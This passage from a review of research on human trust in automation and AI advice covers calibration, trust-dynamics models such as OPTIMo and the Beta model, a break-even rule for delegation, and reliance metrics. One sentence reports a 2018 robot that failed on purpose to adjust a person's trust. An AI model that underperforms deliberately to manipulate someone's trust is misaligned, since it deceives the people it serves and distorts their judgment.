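- its purpose and range of application, in terms of the user's own goals.

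Lee and See advise trainers to cover the automation's expected reliability, how it works, and which situations affect its behaviour. They also advise trainers to correct workplace gossip about what the system can do. For some decisions that leave a person too little time, they would give the automation final authority, because even well-calibrated trust would come too late to be useful.

Some evidence supports telling people about a system's limits. Wickens and colleagues studied pilots using a display that predicted aircraft paths and was only partly reliable. Knowing that the display could be wrong helped the pilots divide their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data.

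Lee and See also suggest simplifying algorithms, which can mean giving up some capability. They distinguish *trustworthy* automation, which performs well, from *trustable* automation, which people can trust appropriately. Suppose one program pays 95 of Anna's 100 bills correctly but gives no sign of which five are wrong. Another pays 90 correctly and fails only on the ten handwritten ones. As in the earlier example, a wrong payment costs €50 and paying a bill by hand costs €2. If Anna relies on the first program for everything, she loses €250, so she would do better to pay all the bills by hand for €200. With the second, she pays the ten handwritten bills herself and spends €20. The less capable program is worth more to her because she can tell when to use it. Lee and See leave open how often a less capable program is the better choice in practice, and to what extent better displays and training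 could remove the need to choose.

### Problems with the diagram

Comparing trust with capability on the diagonal line requires a common scale, and none exists. Suppose Anna rates her trust at 8 out of 10, and the program gets 85% of her bills right. Reading 8 as 80% would place her slightly below the line, in distrust. But she may use 8 to mean "as good as programs get", which could place her above it. Changing the labels on the rating scale might move her across the line without changing her attitude.

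Comparisons over time avoid part of this problem. If the program's reliability falls from 95% to 60% and Anna still answers 8, her trust has not changed with its capability, whatever 8 means to her. But the comparison doesn't show whether she trusted it too little before or trusts it too much now. Later researchers dealt with the missing unit by asking whether each decision to rely on a system had a good result.

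The horizontal axis also has a problem, because capability is not one number. The success rate of Anna's program varies by function, kind of bill and time of the month. With four functions, three kinds of bill and two parts of the month, there are 24 combinations. A hundred bills would leave about four for each, and a single error among four changes the measured reliability by 25 percentage points. A reviewer who wants to judge trust at a finer level therefore has less evidence about each part of it.

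Errors also differ in seriousness. One program may get five bills in 100 wrong by a cent, and another may pay five in 100 twice. Both are 95% reliable, but it would be strange to trust them equally. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust. Studies that looked for a point below which trust drops quickly put it at 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system and context.

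A person can also reach the diagonal by luck. Baltes and colleagues describe a philosophical distinction between *well-grounded* trust, which fits the system's real capability, and *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. If Anna believes an advertisement that promises 90% accuracy, and the program happens to achieve it, her trust is well-grounded but unjustified. If she carefully reads test reports that someone has forged, her trust is justified but not well-grounded. Anna would be on the diagonal in the first case, even though believing the next program's advertisement could cost her money.

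### Is trust a folk model?

A more basic objection is that terms like trust explain nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors research is prone to folk models, everyday ideas that pass for scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, the idea that automation makes people stop paying proper attention.

They made three criticisms of folk models. The models replace one label with another, when researchers should break a large idea into parts they can measure. No result could prove the models false. People also apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

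Suppose an accident investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, but her only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Her explanation just repeats the event in other words, and it would fit any missed warning. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

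Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defended the concepts of trust, situation awareness and mental workload against the same criticism. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can disprove claims about them.

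The experiments on trust give their reply some support. Muir expected predictability to come before faith, but the data contradicted her. Lee and Moray found that operators weigh trust against self-confidence, and their data could also have contradicted this claim, because they collected the ratings separately from the record of who controlled the pump. These results test particular claims about trust, but they do not establish that a single attitude lies behind all the ratings.

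The evidence for complacency is weaker. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), whom Lee and See cite, used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and those with low scores only 18.7%, the opposite of what the word "complacency" suggests. The result also shows that a claim about complacency can be shown to be wrong if researchers measure complacency separately from the missed failures it is supposed to explain.

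Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, considers Lee and See's definition of trust robust and says the disagreement is about how to measure it. Researchers have made dozens of tools for this. One uses nine criteria that intelligence agencies traditionally apply to the work of human analysts, and its results agree surprisingly well with more established trust questionnaires. That may mean the tools measure the same attitude, or that people who like a system rate it highly on any questionnaire.

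Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is a useful constraint on reading a log. A log might show that Anna approved 40 payments without opening the bills. A reviewer who says she overtrusted the program is making a claim about her attitude, and if the approvals are the only evidence for it, the reviewer has only renamed her behaviour.

### From calibration to responsivity

Lee later helped to revise the 2004 paper's aim. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) reviewed subsequent research and argued that the focus on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as results for the whole system, such as cooperation and the ability to recover from trouble. They wrote that the goal is to support a process of trusting through *responsivity*, the automation's ability to respond to people, rather than to maximise trust or even to calibrate it.

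Chiou and Lee's framework has four parts: the situation in which someone makes a decision, the signals through which people interpret the automation (semiotics), the sequence of interactions, and strategy. Lee and See mainly ask how the automation's behaviour and displays affect a person's trust. Chiou and Lee treat influence as mutual, and also ask how people can change the automation and how people and automation can resolve conflicting goals.

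Anna's program may pay each bill at once to avoid late fees, while she wants to keep money in her account until payday. Even if the program were 100% reliable, she might revoke its permission. Better calibration would not help, because she already knows exactly what the program will do. A responsive program would let her say when she needs the money and would adjust its schedule. Her revocation would then be part of working out an arrangement, and a reviewer would be wrong to treat it as a drop in trust.

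Responsivity also makes capability harder to determine. If Anna corrects the program's reading of the plumber's bills and it learns from her, its score on handwriting might rise from 50 to 80. Her corrections would then have raised the level of trust that is appropriate. A reviewer would have to compare her trust in March with what the program could do in March, not what it can do now.

The revised account still includes calibration. Chiou describes Lee and See's model as a narrower concept of trust that suits *supervisory control*, where a person monitors a machine and decides whether to rely on it or act on its warnings. Matching people's expectations to the automation's capability is still a primary goal in such tasks. The broader framework includes this view under semiotics, and she sees no conflict in using both. She thinks the narrower concept falls short for more autonomous, interactive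 systems that work in less predictable surroundings. Shared values and how people and automation depend on each other may matter more in those cases.

Chiou presents this last point as a hypothesis, and the 2023 paper reviews other people's work, so neither shows that responsive systems lead to better decisions than well-calibrated users do. The two aims also apply to different decisions. When Anna approves or refuses a single payment, she needs to know whether the program has the amount right, so calibration is directly relevant. When she decides over several months which bills to hand over and on what terms, it also matters whether the program adapts to the limits she sets.

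## 2006 to 2021: measuring and modelling trust as it changes

Lee and See described trust as part of a loop, in which each new experience of the automation can change it. Most later experiments still measured trust once, usually with a questionnaire at the end. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) calls this the "snapshot" view. A snapshot cannot distinguish a person who lost trust and regained it from one whose trust never changed. Some researchers therefore asked for ratings often enough to plot how trust changed, as Lee and Moray had done in 1992. Others built models to estimate trust at moments when no rating was taken.

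### Ratings during a robot's run

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped early, midway or late in a run. The operators could switch between modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. The drops affected their trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. The operators also tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone who handled a run badly might therefore trust the robot less afterwards, even if it had worked properly.

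The next experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust while the robot was running. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but ratings collected after the run did not show this loss. Trust was also slow to change. When the robot gave feedback about its own confidence, people changed how they divided control with it, independently of how much they trusted it. An increase in logged takeovers after a confidence display is added is therefore weak evidence that people came to trust the robot less.

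Researchers can compare whole curves by the area under each one. In an invented example, a robot asks Ines and Jonas eight times during a run whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each rise adds 1 to a running total that starts at 0, and each fall subtracts 1. The robot fails early in Ines's run and late in Jonas's.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
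| Ines | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Jonas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

The area here is the sum of the eight values. A rating at the end would show that Jonas had lost trust and Ines had not, though Ines spent more of the run below her starting level of trust than Jonas spent below his. The area reflects this difference, but not the order of events. A total of −6 could also come from six prompts at −1, a mild doubt lasting most of the run. Longer runs also tend to produce larger areas, so areas are comparable only between runs of similar length.

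A higher trust curve is not necessarily better. According to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants, operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. Feedback on the robot's status could also raise trust, but it increased the operators' workload.

### Trust during an automated drive

Researchers at Ulm University measured trust repeatedly during a shorter and more familiar task. In two experiments published in 2019, participants sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They could play a game on a tablet but had to supervise the car. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

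The first experiment had 31 participants. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive and went into a safe mode designed to signal, slow down and stop at the side of the road. The second experiment had 47 participants in four groups. Some learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and practised with a malfunction. Others heard only that the car had a safe mode. The table gives the average ratings of four groups from the two experiments.

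| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One rating later | Last rating in automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

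For the first group, the columns show trust ratings at the same points of the drive. Trust rose over the drive when nothing went wrong. A malfunction lowered it, but it recovered after one trouble-free stretch. Participants who had been told what could go wrong showed no significant drop after the malfunction, and the information had not significantly lowered their trust before it.

These averages come from groups of 11 to 16 people, so the lack of a drop in the last group is only moderate evidence that the explanation worked. The informed participants had also practised with a malfunction, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the practice. The malfunction was also mild. The car failed to complete the drive but stopped safely at the roadside, which was evidence that its safe mode worked, so a driver could reasonably trust it about as much as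 before.

In the first experiment, the car also asked drivers to take over when it reached the limits of its abilities, once early on and once at the end. The first request briefly lowered trust. Trust fell again after the second and was still lower at the final rating, but the experiment ended too soon to show whether it would have recovered. A log would show each request as a transfer of control to the driver. Unless the log also records whether the car or the driver started the transfer, a reviewer could mistake the car's request for a driver's revocation.

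### Gao and Lee: why the takeover comes late

A trust curve does not show when a person will take over. Gao and Lee's 2006 model connects the two by adding a third quantity, the person's *preference* for automatic over manual control. It builds on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. In simplified form, the equation is:

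Preference(t) = (1 − s) × Preference(t−1) + s × [Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + random error

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly preference follows the difference between trust and self-confidence. The person switches to automatic control when preference rises above an upper threshold, switches to manual control when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise stays in the current mode. Trust and self-confidence also change gradually, as the person's beliefs about the automation and their own skill change. As in Lee and See's loop, the person can update these beliefs only from performance they can see.

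In this invented example, s is 0.2, the thresholds are +1 and −1, and there is no random error. At first, the operator's trust exceeds her self-confidence by 3 points. A fault then reverses the difference for five decisions before the pump is repaired. For simplicity, her trust returns as soon as she hears of the repair.

| Decision | Trust minus self-confidence | Preference | Pump mode |
|---|---|---|---|
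| Start | +3 | 3.00 | Automatic |
| 1 | −3 | 1.80 | Automatic |
| 2 | −3 | 0.84 | Automatic |
| 3 | −3 | 0.07 | Automatic |
| 4 | −3 | −0.54 | Automatic |
| 5 | −3 | −1.03 | Manual |
| 6 | +3 | −0.23 | Manual |
| 7 | +3 | 0.42 | Manual |
| 8 | +3 | 0.93 | Manual |
| 9 | +3 | 1.35 | Automatic |

The operator takes over on the fifth decision, although her trust in the automatic controller fell below her self-confidence on the first. On decisions 6 to 8, she runs the pump by hand even though she trusts the controller more than herself. If these delays are realistic, a reviewer who checks only the minutes before a revocation may not find its cause.

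Gao and Lee's simulations reproduced the inertia that Lee and Moray had seen in real operators. The equation can therefore produce inertia, but so can other mechanisms, such as the simpler rule in Ben's example.

### OPTIMo: estimating trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015), the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, estimates a person's trust from their behaviour while they work, whereas Gao and Lee reasoned from trust to behaviour. Xu and Dudek designed it for teams in which a robot does a task and a human supervisor occasionally takes control to help. The robots in Xu's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), included aerial drones, wheeled robots and autonomous cars.

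OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, which means that it keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and revises these probabilities at every step. Trust itself is hidden. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the information that OPTIMo uses to estimate it:

- whether the robot succeeded;
- whether the person intervened;
- the person's reports that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same;
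- the person's ratings of trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

This example uses invented probabilities and only two levels of trust, high and low. Kira supervises a drone that follows a coastline, and the model starts with an 80% probability that her trust is high.

First, the drone drifts inland. Suppose a failure like this turns high trust into low trust a quarter of the time and leaves low trust low. The probability of high trust then falls from 80% to 60% (0.8 × 0.75).

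Next, Kira takes over the controls. Suppose she does this 20% of the time when her trust is high and 60% when it is low. The probability of high trust and a takeover is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability of low trust and a takeover is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The first is a third of the total, so the probability of high trust drops from 60% to 33%. If she had left the drone alone, that probability would have risen to 75%.

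Finally, Kira reports that her trust is high. If she gives this answer 90% of the time when it is true and 30% when it is not, the probability goes back up to 60%. A single report can therefore reverse most of the drop that followed a takeover.

The estimate depends on how often Kira takes over at each level of trust. If she likes flying and takes over 50% of the time even when her trust is high, a takeover only lowers the probability that her trust is high from 60% to 56%. OPTIMo therefore fits its parameters to each person, which requires enough of Kira's own trust ratings as well as her log of takeovers.

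Xu reports that the model predicted trust more accurately than several existing techniques and could update its estimate in real time. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) later combined the model with Lee and Moray's time-series equation. Other researchers have built robots that act on such estimates. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) sometimes failed on purpose in order to adjust a person's trust.

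### The Beta model: counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang proposed a simpler model that uses the automation's record of successes and failures, not the person's behaviour. They wanted it to reproduce three earlier findings: that current trust depends on previous trust, that failures usually affect trust more than successes, and that trust stabilizes with experience.

The model has two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the good:

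Trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before using the system. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability distribution from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on α and β. As α and β grow, the distribution becomes narrower, so its width indicates how certain the prediction is.

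Suppose Anna starts with α = 2 and β = 2, a success has a weight of 1, and a failure has a weight of 3. Her trust in her bill-paying program begins at 2/4, or 0.5.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.857 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.706 |
| After 18 further successes | 30 | 5 | 0.857 |

The failure raised β by a factor of 2.5, from 2 to 5. For trust to return to its old value, α must grow by the same factor, from 12 to 30, which takes 18 successes. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is (wᶠ/wˢ) × trust/(1 − trust), where trust is measured just before the failure. Anna would need 3 successes at a trust of 0.5 and 57 at 0.95.

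The size of the drop depends on how much experience she has with the program. If it fails on her first bill, her trust falls from 0.5 to 0.286. If it fails after 100 successes, her trust falls from 0.981 to 0.953. When trust is very low, a success can have a larger effect than a failure. At α = 2 and β = 20, one success raises trust by 0.040, while one failure lowers it by 0.011.

In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final value. Ten successes and one failure leave Anna's trust at 0.706 whether the failure came first or last. However, an early failure keeps her trust lower for most of the period, so the area under the curve is smaller. This may explain why Desai and colleagues found that ratings taken after a run hid the effect of early drops. If people give extra weight to recent events, as Lee and Moray's equation implies, a late failure should lower the final rating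 more than an early one, and the Beta model's final value would not reflect that difference.

If the program's reliability r stays constant, trust approaches a fixed value:

Long-run trust = r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

With Anna's weights, a program that is 90% reliable leads to a trust of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one that is 70% reliable leads to 0.44. If a trust of 0.75 meant that Anna expected 75 successes in 100 bills, she would underestimate the program however long she used it, because each failure counts three times as much as a success. She would reach the diagonal of Lee and See's diagram only if successes and failures had equal weight. But trust may not be an estimate of frequency. If a wrong payment costs Anna far more than a right one saves her, giving more weight to failures could be a sensible way to account for that cost.

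### How well the Beta model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and checked their camera images for threats, but could see only one task at a time. An automatic detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, signalled whether it had found a threat. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and the session took about an hour.

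To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang first estimated the four numbers (the starting α and β and the two weights) for each of the other 38 people to see which values were common. They then chose the values for the remaining person that best fitted both this pattern and that person's own ratings. The model received the ratings from the first 10 trials and one in every 10 after that, and predicted the rest from the detector's successes and failures.

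The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. For most participants, a failure had a larger weight than a success. More frequent ratings reduced the error, from 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials to 0.059 with one every second trial. Extending the initial period from 5 to 40 trials reduced it less, from 0.076 to 0.068.

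The comparison was unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang modified the rival models to use only the drones' performance, which left out the interventions OPTIMo was designed to use. They also did not compare their model with the simple rule of repeating a person's last rating. That rule might have done well, since most people's trust changed little after the early trials, and a log reviewer should know how much a model improves on it.

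The model also assumes that the automation's ability is constant, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that each result is known immediately. A permission log may violate these assumptions. Anna's program may improve with an update, and she may learn in March that it misread a bill in January. In her trust trajectory, that failure belongs under March, because it could not have affected her trust before she knew about it.

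### Three types of person

The model fitted some participants badly. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 people into groups with a clustering method, based on how far their ratings departed from the predictions and how low their trust was on average. Three groups gave the best balance between detail and simplicity:

- *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust with the drones' performance, and it became stable over time.
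- *Oscillators* gave ratings that fluctuated strongly.
- *Disbelievers* had constantly low trust. Four participants almost always reported very low values.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types in a different task, where a robot made recommendations. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot. Oscillators were significantly more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Yang took part in both studies, so a replication by a separate group would make the result more convincing.

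The types also depend partly on the model. Guo and Yang used prediction error to form the groups, so an "oscillator" is in part a person whose trust the Beta model fails to predict. Such a person might be responding to something the model leaves out, such as how hard each image was to judge. They could also be responding to their own actions, since Desai and colleagues found that people based their trust mostly on these.

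Even so, the differences affect how a log should be read. If Anna revokes her program's permission after one error, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that the error was the reason. But a disbeliever might have revoked it after a month without errors, and an oscillator might revoke and restore it several times while the program's performance stays the same. A reviewer who has only one or two of a person's decisions cannot tell these types apart.

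### What carries over from one task to another

Studies of several kinds of task support the finding that failures usually affect trust more than successes do. Guo and Yang cite earlier work on decision aids and on Lee and Moray's plant, and the drone data show the same pattern. There is also good support for the finding that people differ in how their trust develops, although the right number of types is uncertain. Both findings concern trust ratings. They suggest that revocations will tend to follow errors, but they do not show how many errors a given person will accept.

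The speed of recovery depends much more on the task. In the Ulm driving simulator, average trust returned to its earlier level after a single trouble-free stretch. With the invented weights in Anna's example, it took 18 successes. No single pair of weights would fit every system, because a success may take a detector one second or an automated car several minutes. Recovery also depends on how serious the failure was and whether the person expected it. A reviewer therefore cannot use a recovery time from one of these experiments to judge that anyone who restores a permission sooner is overtrusting.

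### One assistant, several tasks

The drone detector performed one task, but people now use the same AI system for many. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether experience with one task affects people's expectations about another. In varying order, 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant to check the grammar of sentences, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

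Each task had 10 trials, for 7,200 in all. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not delegated. After each trial, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right and rated their confidence in their own ability.

Expectations carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gave a difference of about 4 points, perhaps partly because some people give higher numbers throughout. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no additional effect once the analysis included the participants' own estimates. The carryover is a failure of functional specificity, like Elif's, but only a partial one.

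Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since the participants dealt with what looked like the same assistant, and its performance on one task could be reasonable evidence of its general quality. If they made a mistake, it was in how much weight they gave that evidence.

Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Suppose Leo thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right and holds this belief as firmly as if he had already seen four answers. One correct answer should raise his estimate to (0.6 × 4 + 1)/5, or 68%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 48%. If he moved only half as far, his estimate would be 64% after a correct answer or 54% after a wrong one.

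Before the task began, the researchers asked each participant what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong answer, and used the replies to estimate how firmly the participant held a belief. The benchmark therefore came partly from participants' own predictions, and they tended to change their minds less than those predictions implied. This is consistent with the finding that failures weigh more than successes, because the half-rate figure combines updates after both and does not compare them.

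A 10-point rise in the estimate of the AI's accuracy increased the odds of delegation by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14%, in the analysis that included both. The paper's introduction states that self-confidence had no effect once beliefs were taken into account, but the detailed results contradict this and agree with what Lee and Moray found in the pasteurisation plant.

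The AI was always 30% accurate on grammar and 90% accurate on pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a task from the effect of the AI's accuracy on it. Participants also learned the correct answer every time, which made it easy to discover that the AI had improved or was better than they thought. People outside the laboratory often lack such feedback, as Gina did, so their estimates could take even longer to correct.

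Because trust can carry over between tasks, the first permission a person grants for a new task may reflect experience with an earlier one. If Anna lets her program file her tax return on the first day she uses it for taxes, she may trust it because it has paid her electricity bills reliably. A reviewer who saw only the log for tax returns could not tell where that trust came from.

### Trust over months and years

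All these experiments are short compared with the time people spend with automation at work or at home. De Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human-Robot Teams*, proposed an account of longer relationships. Its central idea is *relationship equity*, a store of goodwill that two team members build up or use up as they interact. A robot that has often been helpful would have more goodwill to draw on when it makes a mistake. The theory also covers ways to repair trust that has fallen too low and dampen trust that has risen too high.

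The drone, driving and multi-task experiments do not test this theory, because none of them measured goodwill or followed a person for weeks. The Ulm results fit one part of it, since explaining a malfunction beforehand seemed to protect trust, but many other theories would predict the same. A proper test would compare people whose automation had the same record of successes and failures but who had built up different amounts of goodwill, and see whose trust fell less after the next error.

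Breaks in use are another gap. Konishi notes in *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation on partly automated cars, that it is unclear how trust develops over periods longer than minutes or when a person stops using a system and comes back. The Beta model does not account for forgetting, so if Anna switched her program off in June with a trust of 0.857, the model would still predict 0.857 in September. By then she might have forgotten its good record, or might remember only the bill it paid twice. If she then approved payments one at a time, a reviewer could not tell from the log whether she had lost trust over the summer or was just getting used to the program again.

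## 2015 to 2026: from matching trust to judging decisions

Trust and capability have no common unit, so a decision to rely on a system is easier to score than the trust behind it. Researchers studying AI advice moved towards scoring decisions for different reasons. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on AI explanations, researchers initially tried to get people to follow advice as often as possible. As imperfect AI advisers spread, they began to aim for *appropriate reliance*, though they still define it in different ways. They also hoped that a person and an AI could do better together than either alone.

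### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Merritt and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Are Well-Calibrated Users Effective Users?* They had students screen X-ray images with the help of an automated aid whose reliability changed over time, and measured calibration in three ways:

- how close a student's estimate of the aid's reliability was to the true figure at one point in time;
- how far the estimate moved when the reliability changed;
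- how far the student's trust moved when the reliability changed.

Only the accuracy of the estimate was significantly related to how well students did the task and how often they noticed the aid's failures. That measure concerned a belief about the aid, not trust itself.

This only partly supports the idea that calibration leads to good results. The other two measures may have shown no clear relationship because they were imprecise. Merritt and colleagues measured the students' calibration and did not assign it, so attentive students may have been better at both estimating reliability and reading X-rays.

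### The break-even rule

A short calculation suggests another reason calibration might matter less than expected. Mara runs a shop and uses an AI agent to answer complaints. Answering one herself takes 10 minutes, and she always gets it right. The agent saves her those 10 minutes when it succeeds, but when it fails she spends 70 minutes sorting out the problem, 60 more than if she had answered it herself.

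Call the saving from a success b, the extra cost of a failure c, and the agent's reliability r. The average gain from delegating a task is:

Gain = r × b − (1 − r) × c

Delegating pays when this is above zero, so r × b must exceed (1 − r) × c. Adding r × c to both sides gives r × (b + c) > c, and therefore:

r > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the *break-even reliability*. For Mara it is 60/70, or 0.857. The figure depends heavily on how much a failure costs.

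| A success saves | A failure costs | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 85.7% |
| 10 minutes | 600 minutes | 98.4% |

Suppose Mara knows that the agent is 90% reliable. She might conclude that she should delegate 90% of the complaints, a habit psychologists call probability matching. The table shows her average gain per complaint if she cannot tell the complaints apart and picks at random which ones to delegate. The last column shows the same choices with an agent that is 80% reliable.

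| Share of complaints delegated | Gain with a 90% reliable agent | Gain with an 80% reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 minutes | −2.0 minutes |
| 80% | 2.4 minutes | −3.2 minutes |
| 90% | 2.7 minutes | −3.6 minutes |
| All | 3.0 minutes | −4.0 minutes |

Mara should delegate every complaint to the 90% reliable agent, which saves her an average of 3 minutes on each, and none to the 80% reliable agent, which loses her an average of 4. Her trust can match the agent's reliability exactly in both cases, but the best share to delegate jumps from 0% to 100% at the break-even reliability.

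Mara's errors of trust therefore do no harm unless they put her on the wrong side of that point. If she thinks the 90% reliable agent is 99% reliable, she overtrusts it but still delegates everything, which is the right choice. If she thinks it is 84% reliable, her estimate is closer to the truth, but she delegates nothing and loses 3 minutes on every complaint. Something similar could have weakened the relationship that Merritt and colleagues found, though their experiment did not test this.

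Mara should delegate only some of the complaints if she can tell which ones the agent handles well. Suppose 75 of every 100 are simple, and the agent gets 72 of those right and 18 of the other 25. Its overall reliability is still 90%, but its reliability is 96% on simple complaints, which is above the break-even point, and 72% on difficult ones, which is below it. Delegating only the simple ones saves 540 minutes (72 × 10 − 3 × 60), compared with 300 for delegating everything and 225 for delegating 75 at random.

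Mara can also check the agent's work. If she can spot every failure by reading each reply for 2 minutes before it goes out, she loses only those 2 minutes when the agent fails, because she then answers the complaint as she would have anyway. Her average gain per complaint with the 90% reliable agent rises from 3 minutes to 7 (0.9 × 10 − 2). The 80% reliable agent, which she should not use unchecked, now saves her 6 minutes. Checking every reply is better than checking none as long as a check takes less than (1 − r) × c, which is 6 minutes for the first agent and 12 for the second.

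The rule assumes that Mara cares only about the average result. If ten failures in one week would ruin her shop's reputation, she has reason to delegate less. The rule also leaves out what she learns by delegating. Occasionally trying an agent below the break-even point can show her that it has improved, which Gina never discovered about her bill-paying program.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

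Researchers who judge reliance usually need to know what a person would have done without the AI. In a common design, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this sequence to define two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
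- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose Anna reads the amount on each bill before she sees her program's reading. They disagree on 60 bills, and one of them is right each time. The program is right on 40 of these bills, and Anna switches to its answer on 30, so her RAIR is 75%. She is right on the other 20 but keeps her answer on only 8, so her RSR is 40%.

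Both figures are necessary, because a person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. A change to the system can also raise one figure and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people shown explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people shown explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people shown no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The size of both effects is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0 to 33% for the difference in RAIR and 1 to 25% for the difference in RSR.

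An overall score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small overall gain therefore does not show that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

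Neither ratio counts cases where Anna and the program make the same mistake, even if Anna then notices and corrects it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that little research has examined whether they are valid in different fields. Both ratios also require a first answer from the person and a known right answer, but a person who approves an AI agent's action has often formed no answer of their own beforehand.

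### Relying too much, or on the wrong things

Judging Anna's reliance by counting her mistakes also leads to contradictory conclusions. She accepted wrong readings on 12 bills and rejected right ones on 10, so she appears to have relied on the program too much. But she ended up with 38 correct amounts and would have had 40 if she had always followed the program, which suggests she relied on it too little.

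Guo, Wu and colleagues found this contradiction in published research in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). (Ziyang Guo is not the Guo who developed the Beta model.) They also objected that the usual definition treats every mistake as equally bad. Following the AI when it was almost as likely as the person to be right is a smaller mistake than following it when it was far less likely.

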